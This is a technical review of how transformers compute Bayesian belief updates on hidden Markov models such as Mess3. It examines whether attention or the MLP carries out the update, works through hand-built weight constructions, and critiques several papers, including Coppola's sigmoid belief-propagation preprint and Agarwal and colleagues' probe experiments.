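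$$A_{d,s}\, v_s = \zeta^{\,d-s} c(z_s) \;\text{ for } s < d, \qquad e_d + A_{d,d}\, v_d = c(z_d)$$

It follows that the attention on a given past token should fall by a factor of $\zeta$ with every further step. All value vectors for the same token should point in the same direction, as should that token's embeddings. A value vector should be shorter where attention to its position is stronger, because only the product of its length and the attention weight matters.

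The last prediction helps with a difficulty that the softmax creates. Attention weights must sum to one, but the factors 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on sum to more than one, and their sum depends on the position. Suppose the weights on past tokens, starting with the most recent, are always 0.275, 0.151, 0.083 and so on. On a long sequence they total 0.611, which leaves 0.389 for the current token. If the value vectors are twice as long as the corrections, the past tokens contribute 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on of their corrections, as the formula requires. The current token contributes 0.778 of its correction through attention, and its embedding supplies the remaining 0.222.

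The attention softmax in this network divides by a total, but it doesn't perform the renormalization in Bayes' rule. That renormalization divides by a total that depends on which tokens have appeared, and the attention weights here hardly depend on the tokens.

The trained network largely matched the predictions. Its attention weights fell off at the predicted rate, and its value vectors formed three clusters, one per token, pointing to the corners of a triangle. The embeddings lay near the center. Attention from the second position to the first was much stronger than attention to the previous token at later positions, and the first value vector was correspondingly short. However, the embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

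These tests check relations among the weights. The formula uses the learned attention weights to predict the length of a value vector, so the theory does not derive every number from the HMM alone. The relations could easily have failed, though, because the architecture does not force attention to decay by a factor of $1 - 3x$ per step.

### A negative factor needs a second head

When $x$ is above $1/3$, the process is more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay, and $\zeta$ becomes negative. At $x = 0.5$ the process never stays in the same state, and $\zeta = -0.5$. A token 0 one step ago is then evidence against being in state 0 now, while a token 0 two steps ago is weaker evidence for it. The corrections alternate in sign and shrink with each step further back.

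A single head can't produce this pattern because its weights are never negative and it has one set of value vectors. It could give all past tokens a negative effect, but it could not make the sign alternate. With two heads whose value vectors point in opposite directions, one head can cover the even distances and the other the odd ones. Each head's weight on a given token is then multiplied by $\zeta^2$ every two steps.

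The trained networks behaved as this argument predicts. With one head at $x = 0.5$, the network learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, it recovered the geometry, and the heads' attention patterns combined into the predicted alternation. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between fractals because it comes from changing the architecture and seeing the predicted failure. The one-head network also had an MLP, but it could not make up for what attention had failed to deliver.

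### How the additive estimate differs from the exact belief

The table compares the two at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$.

| Tokens, in order | Additive estimate | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| 0, 0 | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) |
| 0, 1 | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0.827, 0.086, 0.086) | (0.788, 0.106, 0.106) |
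| a long run of 0s | (0.926, 0.037, 0.037) | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) |
| a long run of 0s, then 1 | (0.526, 0.437, 0.037) | (0.429, 0.429, 0.143) |

The additive estimate and the exact belief agree by construction after one token. On a run of 0s, the additive estimate for state 0 climbs to 0.926, while the exact belief levels off at $9/11$, or 0.818. The additive rule counts some evidence twice. A second 0 is less surprising after the first, so it should change the belief less, but the additive rule gives it full weight.

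The last two rows isolate the effect of renormalization. After a long run of 0s, spreading turns the exact belief into $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. Whether the next token is 0 or 1, its evidence multiplies the entry for state 2 by 0.2, giving 0.04. But the entries total 0.44 after another 0 and 0.28 after a 1, so dividing by the total gives a belief in state 2 of 0.091 after the 0 and 0.143 after the 1.

So the observer becomes more confident in state 2 on seeing a 1, although a 1 is no better evidence for state 2 than a 0. The whole difference comes from the division. The additive estimate for state 2 is 0.037 in both cases because tokens 0 and 1 have the same correction for that state, so something after attention has to supply the difference.

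Using the additive estimate instead of the exact belief raises the next-token loss by only about 0.001 nats after the long run of 0s, and by about 0.002 nats when a 1 follows the run. Gradient descent nevertheless produced a correction good enough to visibly reproduce the exact geometry. Anyone who removes the correction and looks only at the loss will need to measure the loss very precisely to see the effect.

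### Two definitions of the correction

The February 2025 preprint contains an inconsistency that affects some of these numbers. It describes each correction as a difference between conditional probabilities, as above, but its appendix builds the correction from $T^{(z)}$ with each row divided by its sum, and treats the two definitions as equivalent.

For Mess3, the rescaled matrix turns a uniform belief into $(0.522, 0.239, 0.239)$ after token 0, but the true conditional probabilities are $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. Row $i$ of the matrix gives the probabilities of the new state given previous state $i$ and token $z$. Averaging the rows with equal weights ignores that the token is also evidence about the previous state. Token 0 is more likely if the process was in state 0 (0.48) than if it was in either of the others (0.26).

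Because of Mess3's symmetry, the two corrections point in exactly the same direction, and the rescaled one is 71 percent as long. Their fractals therefore have the same shape and differ only in size. PCA plots can't show which correction the network uses, because the linear map between activations and beliefs can stretch everything by any amount. The preprint's caption for its comparison of geometries cites the formula with the rescaled matrix, but either formula would give the same plotted shape and the same predictions about attention weights and the directions of the value vectors.

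Whether the additive rule overshoots on repeated tokens depends on the definition. With the rescaled matrix, a long run of 0s leads to 0.754, below the exact 0.818. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between successive steps under the additive rule, where each further 0 moves the estimate 0.55 times as far as the previous one. Under exact updating, this ratio falls from 0.51 for the second 0 to 0.40 for the third and 0.36 for the fourth. A 0 and a 1 also still have the same effect on state 2, so the argument about division doesn't depend on the definition.

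### Why the fit depends on alpha

Piotrowski and colleagues report that the additive formula closely matches the activations after attention when $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range the deviations gradually increase, though the overall structure remains similar. They show the geometric match in side-by-side plots but don't measure it numerically. Simplex says the theory works well but not perfectly on these activations, and that there are a few leads on the deviations.

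In the formula, $\alpha$ appears only in the factor $\alpha - 1/3$. For a given $x$, changing $\alpha$ therefore rescales the predicted fractal, and rotates it by 180° when $\alpha$ falls below $1/3$, but doesn't change its shape. The only exception is $\alpha = 1/3$, where the tokens carry no information and the fractal shrinks to a point. If the measured shape changes with $\alpha$, the network is doing something that the formula can't describe, whatever the size of the corrections.

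It makes sense that the formula works best around $1/3$, where each token is weak evidence. Bayes' rule is nearly additive there because the interactions between tokens are products of small numbers. As $\alpha$ moves away from $1/3$, these interactions grow faster than the corrections do, so a network can improve its predictions more by departing from the formula.

At high $\alpha$ the additive estimate stops being a probability distribution. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $x = 0.15$, after two 0s in a row, the estimate is $(1.212, -0.106, -0.106)$, while the exact belief is $(0.970, 0.015, 0.015)$. The rescaled matrix also produces negative entries here. At $x = 0.15$, using the true conditional probabilities, the estimate stays within the triangle of valid beliefs for every sequence only if $\alpha$ is between about 0.18 and 0.63, which is close to the reported range. At $x = 0.5$ the limits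 are about 0.13 and 0.58.

The agreement may be a coincidence. Activations aren't probabilities, so a network could store a vector with negative entries and have a later component correct it. Leaving the triangle is better read as a sign of how much the two rules differ. By that measure, the setting that Shai and colleagues used, $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, is far outside the range where the additive formula has support. Two 0s there already give state 0 an additive "probability" of 1.29, and ten give it about 3.1. The two-stage explanation might still hold for such a network in some modified form, but the correction after attention would have to be much larger.

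### What the MLP has to compute

The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so if the additive estimate and the final belief use the same directions and scale, the MLP only has to add the difference between them. After a long run of 0s, that difference is $(-0.108, 0.054, 0.054)$. If a 1 then arrives, it becomes $(-0.097, -0.008, 0.106)$. The same MLP therefore has to lower the estimate for a state that repeated tokens favor and raise it for a state that conflicting tokens don't favor.

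Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP's effect as a continuous warping that stretches some regions and compresses others while preserving their arrangement. They don't say which function the MLP computes, how its 256 hidden units divide the work, or whether anything inside it corresponds to a product or a total. Two different mechanisms would fit what they observed. The MLP might compute something like Bayes' rule, with identifiable factors and a division. Or it might have learned a smooth function that approximates the right answers for sequences of up to ten tokens, with no separate renormalization step.

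The additive estimate alone also doesn't contain quite all the information the MLP needs. A long run of 0s followed by a 1 leads to the exact belief $(3/7, 3/7, 1/7)$, and so does a long run of 1s followed by a 0. Their additive estimates differ, at $(0.526, 0.437, 0.037)$ and $(0.437, 0.526, 0.037)$, so a map that perfectly preserved the arrangement of points would keep them apart. In this part of the triangle, sequences that end in different tokens can also have nearly identical additive estimates but slightly different exact beliefs. The resulting errors are small, around 0.01 to 0.02 in a belief entry in the cases that are easy to check by hand. The MLP could avoid them if the residual stream also carried the identity of the newest token in another direction, and its 64 dimensions leave plenty of room for that.

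The MLP may also convert probabilities to logarithms for the output softmax. In the worked example, the next-token probabilities run from 0.28 to 0.44. Over this narrow range the logarithm is almost linear, departing from the line joining its endpoints by less than 6 percent of its total change. A fractal of log-probabilities would look nearly the same as a fractal of beliefs, so the plots can't show which of the two the MLP produces.

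### What lies between the two measurements

Good evidence supports the claim that the exact geometry appears only after attention, but this is almost unavoidable in a one-layer network whose attention weights barely depend on the tokens. The more informative finding is that training produced such weights even though the architecture allows weights that depend strongly on the tokens.

The evidence that the correction happens in the MLP is weaker than the evidence that it happens after attention. The preprint reports no experiment that removes or replaces the MLP. It also calls the network a standard transformer without mentioning layer normalization, which usually comes immediately before the MLP. If the networks had layer normalization, both its division and the MLP acted between the two measurements. The additive estimate lies far from uniform when the tokens agree and close to it when they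 conflict, so dividing by a quantity that grows with that distance would remove some of the overshoot on repeated tokens before the MLP. Comparing the residual stream at these two points can't separate the contributions of the division and the MLP.

Another complication is that the belief triangle is probably not the largest source of variation in the final stream. Mess3 treats its three tokens alike, so in a network that does the same, the triangle should appear as two principal components of about equal size. In the preprint, the two largest components after attention at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$ fit this pattern, with 46 and 42 percent of the variance. After the MLP, the three largest have 49, 27 and 21 percent, and the triangle probably corresponds to the second and third. At $\alpha = 0.2$, one component accounts for 96 percent of the variance after the MLP, which an equilateral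 triangle could not produce.

Piotrowski and colleagues don't identify this extra component. It might encode position, or it might be a by-product of training with no effect on the predictions. Either way, the MLP seems to do more than correct beliefs, so deleting the whole layer would remove its other effects along with the correction.

### Deeper networks and other processes

The version published at ICML 2025 keeps one-layer networks as its main case and adds networks with several layers. Piotrowski and colleagues report that in these networks too, the first attention layer carries out the additive update and the later layers refine the result. Unlike the first attention layer, the second can read estimates from earlier positions after the first MLP has corrected them. Those estimates depend on several tokens jointly, so even fixed attention weights would no longer limit the network to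 a sum of per-token terms.

Mess3 doesn't seem to need more than one layer. When Piotrowski and colleagues varied the number of heads and layers, a single layer with two heads was enough to achieve a low KL divergence from the optimal predictions at every setting they tested. In the four-layer network of Shai and colleagues, the belief geometry was also visible in individual layers and persisted to the final one. The evidence that negative $\zeta$ requires an extra head is therefore stronger than any evidence that Mess3 requires more layers.

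The additive formula does not carry over to every HMM, and it fails completely on RRXOR, a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. Suppose an observer sees a 0 and doesn't know where in the three-bit cycle it falls. From the 0 alone, the observer learns only that if it was the first bit of a triple, that triple starts with 0. One step later, this no longer helps, because the second bit is random and makes the XOR equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. Every correction except the newest token's is exactly zero, and the additive estimate always gives the next bit a 50 percent chance of being 1. But an observer who combines the tokens can work out where the triples begin and then predict every third bit with certainty.

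A transformer that learns RRXOR must therefore carry forward tokens that are uninformative on their own, so that a later component can combine them. On RRXOR, attention can't be adding up finished pieces of the belief the way it does on Mess3. This is consistent with the RRXOR network Shai and colleagues trained, in which the belief was spread across layers.

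## How an MLP can multiply and normalize: constructions with written weights

In the one-layer networks trained on Mess3, the exact belief geometry appears only after the MLP, but nobody knows which function the MLP computes. Writing a network's weights by hand can still show what an MLP can compute and how large it has to be. Multiplying a belief by one token's evidence is easy, and so is dividing by a total that varies little. Multiplying two continuous quantities or postponing division over many tokens takes more resources.

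### Products

Some language models, including the Llama family, use a gated MLP, which contains a multiplication:

$$\mathrm{GatedMLP}(v) = \big(g(vW_{\text{gate}}) \odot vW_{\text{in}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}$$

For the usual activations, $g(a) - g(-a) = a$. Two hidden units with the values $b\,g(a)$ and $b\,g(-a)$ therefore differ by exactly $ab$.

An ordinary MLP has to build the product from squares, using

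$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

GELU makes this cheap because it is curved at zero: for small $x$, $g(x) + g(-x)$ is close to $0.8x^2$. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, use a formula of this kind with four hidden units:

$$ab \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda^2}{8}\left[g\!\left(\tfrac{a+b}{\lambda}\right) + g\!\left(\tfrac{-a-b}{\lambda}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{a-b}{\lambda}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{b-a}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

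The constant $\lambda$ shrinks the inputs to keep them where the curve is close to a parabola. In the worked example, the update for a second token 0 multiplies the spread belief in state 0, which is 0.48, by the evidence, 0.6. The exact product is 0.288.

| $\lambda$ | Estimate of 0.48 × 0.6 | Size of the output weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2400 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.2818 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.2874 | 31 |
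| 100 | 0.28799 | 3,133 |

The error falls as $1/\lambda^2$ while the width stays at four units. But the output weights grow as $\lambda^2$, so they magnify any rounding error in the hidden units by the same factor.

With ReLU, greater accuracy requires more width instead. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it has to approximate each parabola with short straight segments. About 32 units can multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.001, and doubling the units cuts the error to a quarter. Adding layers is more efficient than adding width. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) approximates squares with an error of $2^{-2m-2}$, using a depth that grows in proportion to $m$, and computes products from three squares. The identity above needs only two, and *Neural Networks in Numerical Analysis and Approximation Theory* (2024) uses it to build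 a smaller network. But each transformer block contains only one hidden MLP layer, so a transformer would have to spread a deep construction over several blocks.

Weighting a belief by a token's evidence needs none of this, because a token takes only a few values. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the newest token is $i$ and 0 otherwise. For any $b_i$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i + t_i - 1) = b_i t_i$$

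exactly. In the worked example, evidence multiplies entry $i$ by 0.6 if the token is $i$ and by 0.2 if it isn't, so the weighted entry is $0.2\,b_i + 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i + t_i - 1)$. Six ReLU units can do this for all three states. Hu and colleagues use a similar switch to build a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time, that tracks any HMM with deterministic transitions without error.

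### Division by the total

In the example, the weighted belief $(0.288, 0.052, 0.052)$ sums to 0.392. At this setting of Mess3, the total always lies between 0.28 and 0.44 if the previous belief was normalized. Over this narrow range, the best straight line is within about 3 percent of the reciprocal everywhere, and a few ReLU units would reduce the error further. The network then has to multiply the reciprocal by each entry of the weighted belief, and here both factors vary continuously.

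An MLP with one hidden layer and enough units can skip these stages and approximate the whole update as a single smooth function of the belief and the token, without any unit representing the total. It could therefore renormalize accurately even if a search of its hidden units found no sign of division.

For a wider range of totals, Hu and colleagues use a geometric series. If $u$ is an unnormalized belief with total $s$ between $1/4$ and $3/2$, set $c = 1 - 2s/3$. Then

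$$\frac{u}{s} = \frac{2u}{3}\left(1 + c + c^2 + c^3 + \cdots\right)$$

In the example, the computed belief in state 0 is 0.670 with 8 terms, 0.729 with 16 and 0.7346 with 32, compared with the exact 0.7347. Doubling the number of terms takes only one more squaring and one more product, because $1 + c + c^2 + c^3 = (1 + c)(1 + c^2)$ and longer sums factor in the same way.

Postponing the division makes it harder. After ten tokens, the total for an unbroken run of 0s is more than 20 times the total for the repeating cycle 0, 1, 2. A network that divides at every step only handles totals that differ by a factor of about 1.6.

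### Coppola's sigmoid layer

With only two hypotheses, a sigmoid can multiply and normalize in one operation. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, a single-author preprint that Greg Coppola published in March 2026, builds on this fact. The network works on a factor graph, which consists of true-or-false variables and tables of weights linking pairs of them. In belief propagation, each variable repeatedly collects messages from its neighbors and recomputes its own belief. Coppola encodes each node as one token with eight numbers: its belief, the four entries of its table, its type, its index and a neighbor's index. Two attention heads each fetch one neighbor's belief, and the MLP combines the two beliefs, $p$ and $q$:

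$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}(p) + \mathrm{logit}(q)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds and $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ is the sigmoid, which turns log-odds back into a probability. For two beliefs of 0.8, the left side is $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941$. On the right, each belief has log-odds of 1.386, and the sigmoid of their sum, 2.773, is also 0.941. Dividing by the sigmoid's denominator normalizes the result.

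Coppola makes three main claims about sigmoid transformers. Such a network performs weighted belief propagation on some factor graph, whatever its weights. It can compute exact posteriors on any graph without loops if it has suitable weights and makes as many passes as the length of the graph's longest path. Any sigmoid transformer that produces exact posteriors must have those weights. He says that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified all three claims.

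### Where the log-odds come from

The formula takes log-odds as input, but the attention heads output probabilities. The preprint defines the MLP as $\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2)$, which contains no logarithm, and describes no other component that could convert probabilities to log-odds. Without this conversion, two beliefs of 0.8 give $\sigma(1.6) = 0.832$. Two beliefs of 0.5 carry no information and should give 0.5, but they give 0.731.

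The inner layer could approximate the log-odds over a limited range, but it can't compute them exactly for every belief, because a finite sum of sigmoids is bounded and log-odds are not. The proof of exactness therefore can't apply to the MLP as the preprint defines it. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, not that those definitions describe an ordinary transformer layer.

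If the network stored log-odds in the residual stream instead, attention could add the two log-odds by itself and this update would not need the MLP. Coppola's construction needs the MLP only because it stores beliefs as probabilities, and converting them to log-odds is the hard part of the MLP's work.

The attention step has a smaller gap. In the printed weights, the query-key score is the product of one number from each token, so it is largest for the token with the largest stored number, whether or not that token is the right neighbor. This is easy to fix by storing the sine and cosine of each index, as Hu and colleagues do for positions. The score then depends on the difference between two indices and peaks when they match.

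### What the experiments and the other claims add

For the main experiment, Coppola generated 20,000 graphs, each with two variables and one table whose four entries were drawn at random between 0.05 and 1. He trained a two-layer transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 of them. On the other 2,000, its mean absolute error was 0.00075, which he reports as a 99.3 percent improvement over a baseline.

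The network learned its task well, but the task doesn't test the formula. In these graphs, the posterior for a variable is the sum of two table entries divided by the sum of all four, but the formula doesn't use the table. Since every belief starts at 0.5, the formula would return 0.5 for every variable in every graph. The reported improvement implies a baseline error of about 0.107, roughly what answering 0.5 every time would give.

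The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn to divide by a total that varies considerably. It can't show which component does the dividing, because Coppola used PyTorch's standard encoder, which has layer normalization as well as ReLU activations. He acknowledges that a ReLU network may compute the right answers by a different internal method. In a second experiment, belief propagation came close to the exact posteriors on 500 random graphs with loops, but this tested the algorithm itself, not a transformer.

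The uniqueness claim holds within the narrow family of layers that compute $\sigma(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + w_1\,\mathrm{logit}(q) + b)$. Setting both beliefs, $p$ and $q$, to 0.5 shows that $b$ must be 0, and setting one to 0.5 while varying the other shows that each weight must be 1. This argument assumes that the inputs are log-odds, so it doesn't rule out a layer that approximates the product and the division in another way.

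The "any weights" claim is weaker still, and is closer to a relabelling than to a discovery about trained transformers. Coppola derives the factor graph from the network's own weights and calls the proof definitional. He argues that the identification is still informative because nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation. But the theorem applies to random networks as well as trained ones. With both weights set to 3, for example, the layer turns two beliefs of 0.6 into 0.919, where Bayes' rule gives 0.692, yet this still qualifies as weighted belief propagation under the theorem. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict whether a network's internal values match the posterior over the hidden states that generated its data.

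The restriction to two-way variables also excludes Mess3. Suppose two independent sources each give the belief $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, starting from a uniform prior. The correct combination is $(0.818, 0.091, 0.091)$. Applying the two-way formula to each state separately gives $(0.692, 0.059, 0.059)$, which sums to 0.81. Adding a bias to account for the prior of one third gives $(0.818, 0.111, 0.111)$, which sums to 1.04. Normalizing three states requires summing over all of them, which a sigmoid acting on one entry at a time doesn't do.

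In a March 2026 Hacker News thread on the preprint *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, one commenter pointed out that the features transformers work with are not independent. This matters for HMMs because the state has changed since older tokens appeared, so those tokens are not independent evidence about the current state. Proper belief propagation handles this with a table of transition probabilities, which the formula leaves out.

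### How many layers an HMM needs

In the most direct construction for an HMM, each position would fetch the finished belief from the previous position, apply the transition probabilities, weight the result by the likelihood of the new token, and divide to normalize. Each step is easy, but no position can compute its belief until the previous position's is finished, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, as it does for Coppola's method on a chain of variables.

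Hu and colleagues reduce this to $\lceil\log_2 T\rceil$ layers for $T$ tokens by multiplying update matrices together before computing any belief. Each position starts with the matrix for its own token. In the first layer, it fetches the matrix from one position back and multiplies the two, giving the product for two tokens. The second layer fetches from two positions back, extending the product to four tokens, and the third fetches from four back, extending it to eight.

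This design uses attention only as a lookup, with scores large enough that the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position. The MLP does all the multiplying. When the residual stream already holds $B$, the MLP outputs $(A - I)B$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the residual connection adds this to $B$ to give $AB$.

With $n$ hidden states, the construction needs a residual stream of $2n^2 + 6$ dimensions and $4n^3 + 2n^2$ hidden units. For three states, this is 24 dimensions and 126 units, and ten tokens take four layers. The Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues trained was large enough to meet all three requirements. But its units were ReLUs, and each layer would have had to approximate 27 products with fewer than ten units per product. The network could therefore have implemented the construction only coarsely.

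For HMMs with random transitions, Hu and colleagues postpone the normalizing division to the end. By then the entries may be exponentially small, so the network needs a number of bits proportional to the sequence length to store them. After the last block they add a separate MLP, which a standard transformer does not have. This MLP first finds a suitable scale by a kind of binary search and then sums the geometric series. For ten tokens, the search alone takes 20 layers, five times as many as the matrix products.

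This problem comes from postponing the division. Multiplying any matrix by a positive number leaves the final normalized belief unchanged, so a network could keep its numbers at an ordinary size by dividing each matrix by the sum of its entries after every layer. It would then need a division in every block, but over a much narrower range of values.

Dai and colleagues reuse the tree of products in a proof about transformers that receive several example sequences in their prompt, and also obtain logarithmic depth. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) treats a more general kind of machine, whose computations include the unnormalized products of an HMM. For inputs with a tree structure, attention fetches the results for the two branches and the MLP approximates their product. The depth is logarithmic if the tree is balanced and can grow in proportion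 to the input's length if it isn't. *Dual Filter* (2025) instead designs a new layer, which maps one sequence of beliefs to another and leaves the exact beliefs unchanged. Because this is not a standard transformer layer, it doesn't help to locate the update in one.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't handle every HMM. Hu and colleagues point out that if one could, with precision logarithmic in the sequence length and width polynomial in it, the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal, and most researchers believe they are different. Such limits concern the hardest cases, in which very old tokens still matter.

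Their experiments suggest that long products are harder to learn than normalization. They trained transformers with one to seven layers on sequences of up to 120 tokens. In the two tasks compared here, the training target at every position was the exact result of the update rule, not the next token. The first task, tracking beliefs in a randomly chosen five-state HMM, requires normalization, and a small constant number of layers was enough. The second required only multiplying a vector by one matrix per token, without normalization. On this second task, five-layer transformers finished training with a loss of about 0.1, compared with 0.000002 for a recurrent network, and even seven-layer transformers were accurate only on sequences shorter than 26 tokens.

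The tasks also differ in how long a token's effect lasts. In a random HMM the effect fades quickly, as it does in Mess3 at the setting of the worked example, while the matrices in the second task preserve it indefinitely. A shallow network can evidently learn to output normalized beliefs for processes where the effect fades quickly. But the trained networks contained layer normalization, which the hand-written construction omits, so their success doesn't show that the MLPs performed the division.

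## Transformers given a new inference problem in every sequence

A transformer trained on a single HMM can store its probabilities in the weights. On Mess3, the attention head could discount older tokens at a fixed rate because the same rate suited every sequence. Agarwal and colleagues removed that option by drawing a new HMM for each sequence and describing it at the start of the input. The right discount rate and the evidence each token carries then both vary between sequences. To weight a belief by that evidence, the network has to multiply two numbers that both depend on the input.

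Agarwal and colleagues' networks learned the task well. They conclude from measurements inside the networks that the MLP layers perform most of the numerical update, while attention mainly retrieves the information those layers need. This would extend the MLP account to deeper networks and unfamiliar processes, but the measurements don't separate the components well enough to establish it.

### A new HMM or a new mapping each time

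Each HMM has five hidden states and five tokens, and every row of its transition and emission matrices is drawn uniformly at random from all possible rows. A ten-token header encodes the two matrices, and during training 20 observations follow it. Applying the update rule one token at a time gives the exact belief. Even on a coarse grid there are more than $10^{40}$ possible HMMs, so the network can't memorize the answers. It has nine layers with eight attention heads each, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and MLPs with 1,024 units.

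A second network, with six layers and a residual stream of 192 dimensions, learned one-to-one mappings. Each sequence uses a new random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network receives one pair at a time and predicts the output for each new input. Training used 100,000 of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible pairings. Before pair $k$, the earlier pairs have used up $k-1$ outputs, and each of the $21-k$ others is equally probable.

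Only the HMM task requires a difficult update inside the network. In the mapping task, an output that has appeared once can't appear again, whatever else has happened, so the evidence adds up in log form and the output softmax can normalize it. Suppose one attention head spreads its weight evenly over the outputs so far, and a linear map subtracts 300 times each output's weight from its logit. After 19 outputs, each used output has a logit of about −15.8, compared with 0 for the one that remains, so the used outputs together receive less than 0.00001 of the probability. This solution needs no MLP, so measurements on the mapping network may show how that network works, but they can't show which component Bayesian updating needs.

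### Accuracy and some conflicting figures

Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact prediction. Entropy is the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. It is zero if one outcome is certain and $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ if five outcomes are equally probable. They tested the HMM networks at the training length of 20 observations and at longer lengths.

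| Network | Error at length 20 (bits) | Error at length 50 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0288 |
| Transformer without attention in its top two layers | 0.00157 | 1.79 |
| MLP only | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |

The full transformer's results were nearly the same across five random seeds. They also hardly changed when the researchers renumbered the hidden states, as one would expect if the network uses the header rather than learned associations with particular labels.

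Other figures in the paper don't fit these. In a comparison with Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention, the transformer's HMM error is listed as 0.049 bits, about 650 times the figure for length 20. A check of the full distributions gives an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018, meaning 1.8 percent of the probability is misplaced. But by Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance for a given KL divergence, the average distance should be at most 0.0074. The figures may come from different training runs.

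The description of the task is also inconsistent and incomplete. The network predicts the next token in one passage and the current hidden state in another. The header contains the two matrices but not the probabilities of the first hidden state, which also vary between sequences. Without these probabilities, the network would misjudge the first few tokens, and an error of 0.0015 bits at the first position would account for the whole reported average. The network probably received them in a way the paper doesn't describe. The HMM network's stated size of 2.68 million parameters is also hard to reconcile with its nine layers, which would contain about 7.1 million at the stated widths.

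This casts little doubt on the claim that the transformer learned to use the header, since even an error of 0.049 bits is about an eighth of the MLP-only network's error. But it makes small differences between networks hard to interpret, and the evidence on where the transformer performs these steps depends on such differences.

Mamba's error on the HMM task was about half the transformer's, although Mamba has no softmax over past positions. A network can therefore track these beliefs without an attention softmax, provided it has some other way to combine tokens. Mamba updates its memory with matrices that depend on the input, which gives it multiplication from the start.

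### A probe fitted before each sublayer and applied after it

The main evidence for the MLPs' role comes from linear probes for the entropy of the exact posterior. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a probe to the residual stream just before an attention or MLP sublayer, then applied it, without refitting, just after the sublayer. They report that the probe's error fell most across the MLP sublayers.

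To see what such a fall means, let $r$ be the residual stream before the sublayer, $m$ the vector that the sublayer adds, and $H$ the exact entropy. The probe estimates $H$ as $w \cdot r + b$ and makes an error $e = H - w \cdot r - b$. After the sublayer its error is $e - w \cdot m$, so the mean squared error changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot m)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[e\,(w \cdot m)\big]$$

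The change is negative only if the sublayer's output along $w$ correlates with the probe's earlier mistakes. A least-squares fit leaves mistakes that don't correlate with any linear function of $r$, so a sublayer that only applied a linear map to $r$ couldn't reduce the error, at least on the data used for the fit. Attention could reduce it by bringing in information from other positions. An MLP sublayer has access to only one position, so an improvement across it would be evidence of nonlinear computation there, though the layer normalization at the start of the sublayer could be responsible for some of the improvement.

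A bigger problem is that different beliefs can have the same entropy. In Mess3, the beliefs $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ favor different states, but both have an entropy of 1.37 bits. A component could therefore improve the entropy estimate without improving the network's information about which state is likely.

Conversely, the entropy probe can suddenly improve after the Bayesian update is complete. Suppose the residual stream held the exact belief over the five states and nothing else. The random HMMs treat all five states alike, so the best linear estimate of entropy must give every entry of the belief the same weight. The entries sum to one, so that estimate is a constant and the probe would explain none of the variation in entropy. If the next MLP then computed some measure of confidence from the belief, perhaps while converting it to logits, the probe would improve.

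The figure's caption doesn't specify which task the probes used. In the mapping task, entropy depends only on position and equals $\log_2(21-k)$ before pair $k$. A separate learned vector for each position enters the residual stream before the first layer, so a linear probe could read the entropy from these vectors before the network had done any inference.

The caption also contradicts itself. It defines the plotted quantity as the error after the sublayer minus the error before it and says that negative values are improvements, but the next sentence says that positive values are. Which sign is correct affects the conclusion, because an MLP that wrote large vectors in unrelated directions could easily disturb the old probe and produce a large positive value. The caption does state that the MLPs reduce the error most, so the mistake may be only in the explanation of the sign.

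Even with the sign settled, reusing the old probe favors some components over others, because it measures only what a sublayer writes along the direction $w$. If attention gathered the evidence in new directions and the next MLP moved the result onto $w$, the result would be attributed entirely to the MLP. That would be a serious error on Mess3, where the additive estimate after attention already contains most of the belief. Also fitting a new probe after each sublayer would show how much attention had contributed, and fitting it to the belief instead of its entropy would be better still.

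### Removing whole layers

Agarwal and colleagues also removed layers from the trained networks one at a time. In both tasks, removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold. They take this as evidence that each layer performs a distinct step of the update.

Each removal took out a layer's attention and MLP together, so the results don't show which of them mattered. The tenfold increase is also small in absolute terms, since ten times 0.000075 bits is less than 0.001 bits. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the network failed or became slightly less precise. The later layers also learned to use the missing layer's output, so removing it can do damage even if a retrained network would easily perform well without the layer.

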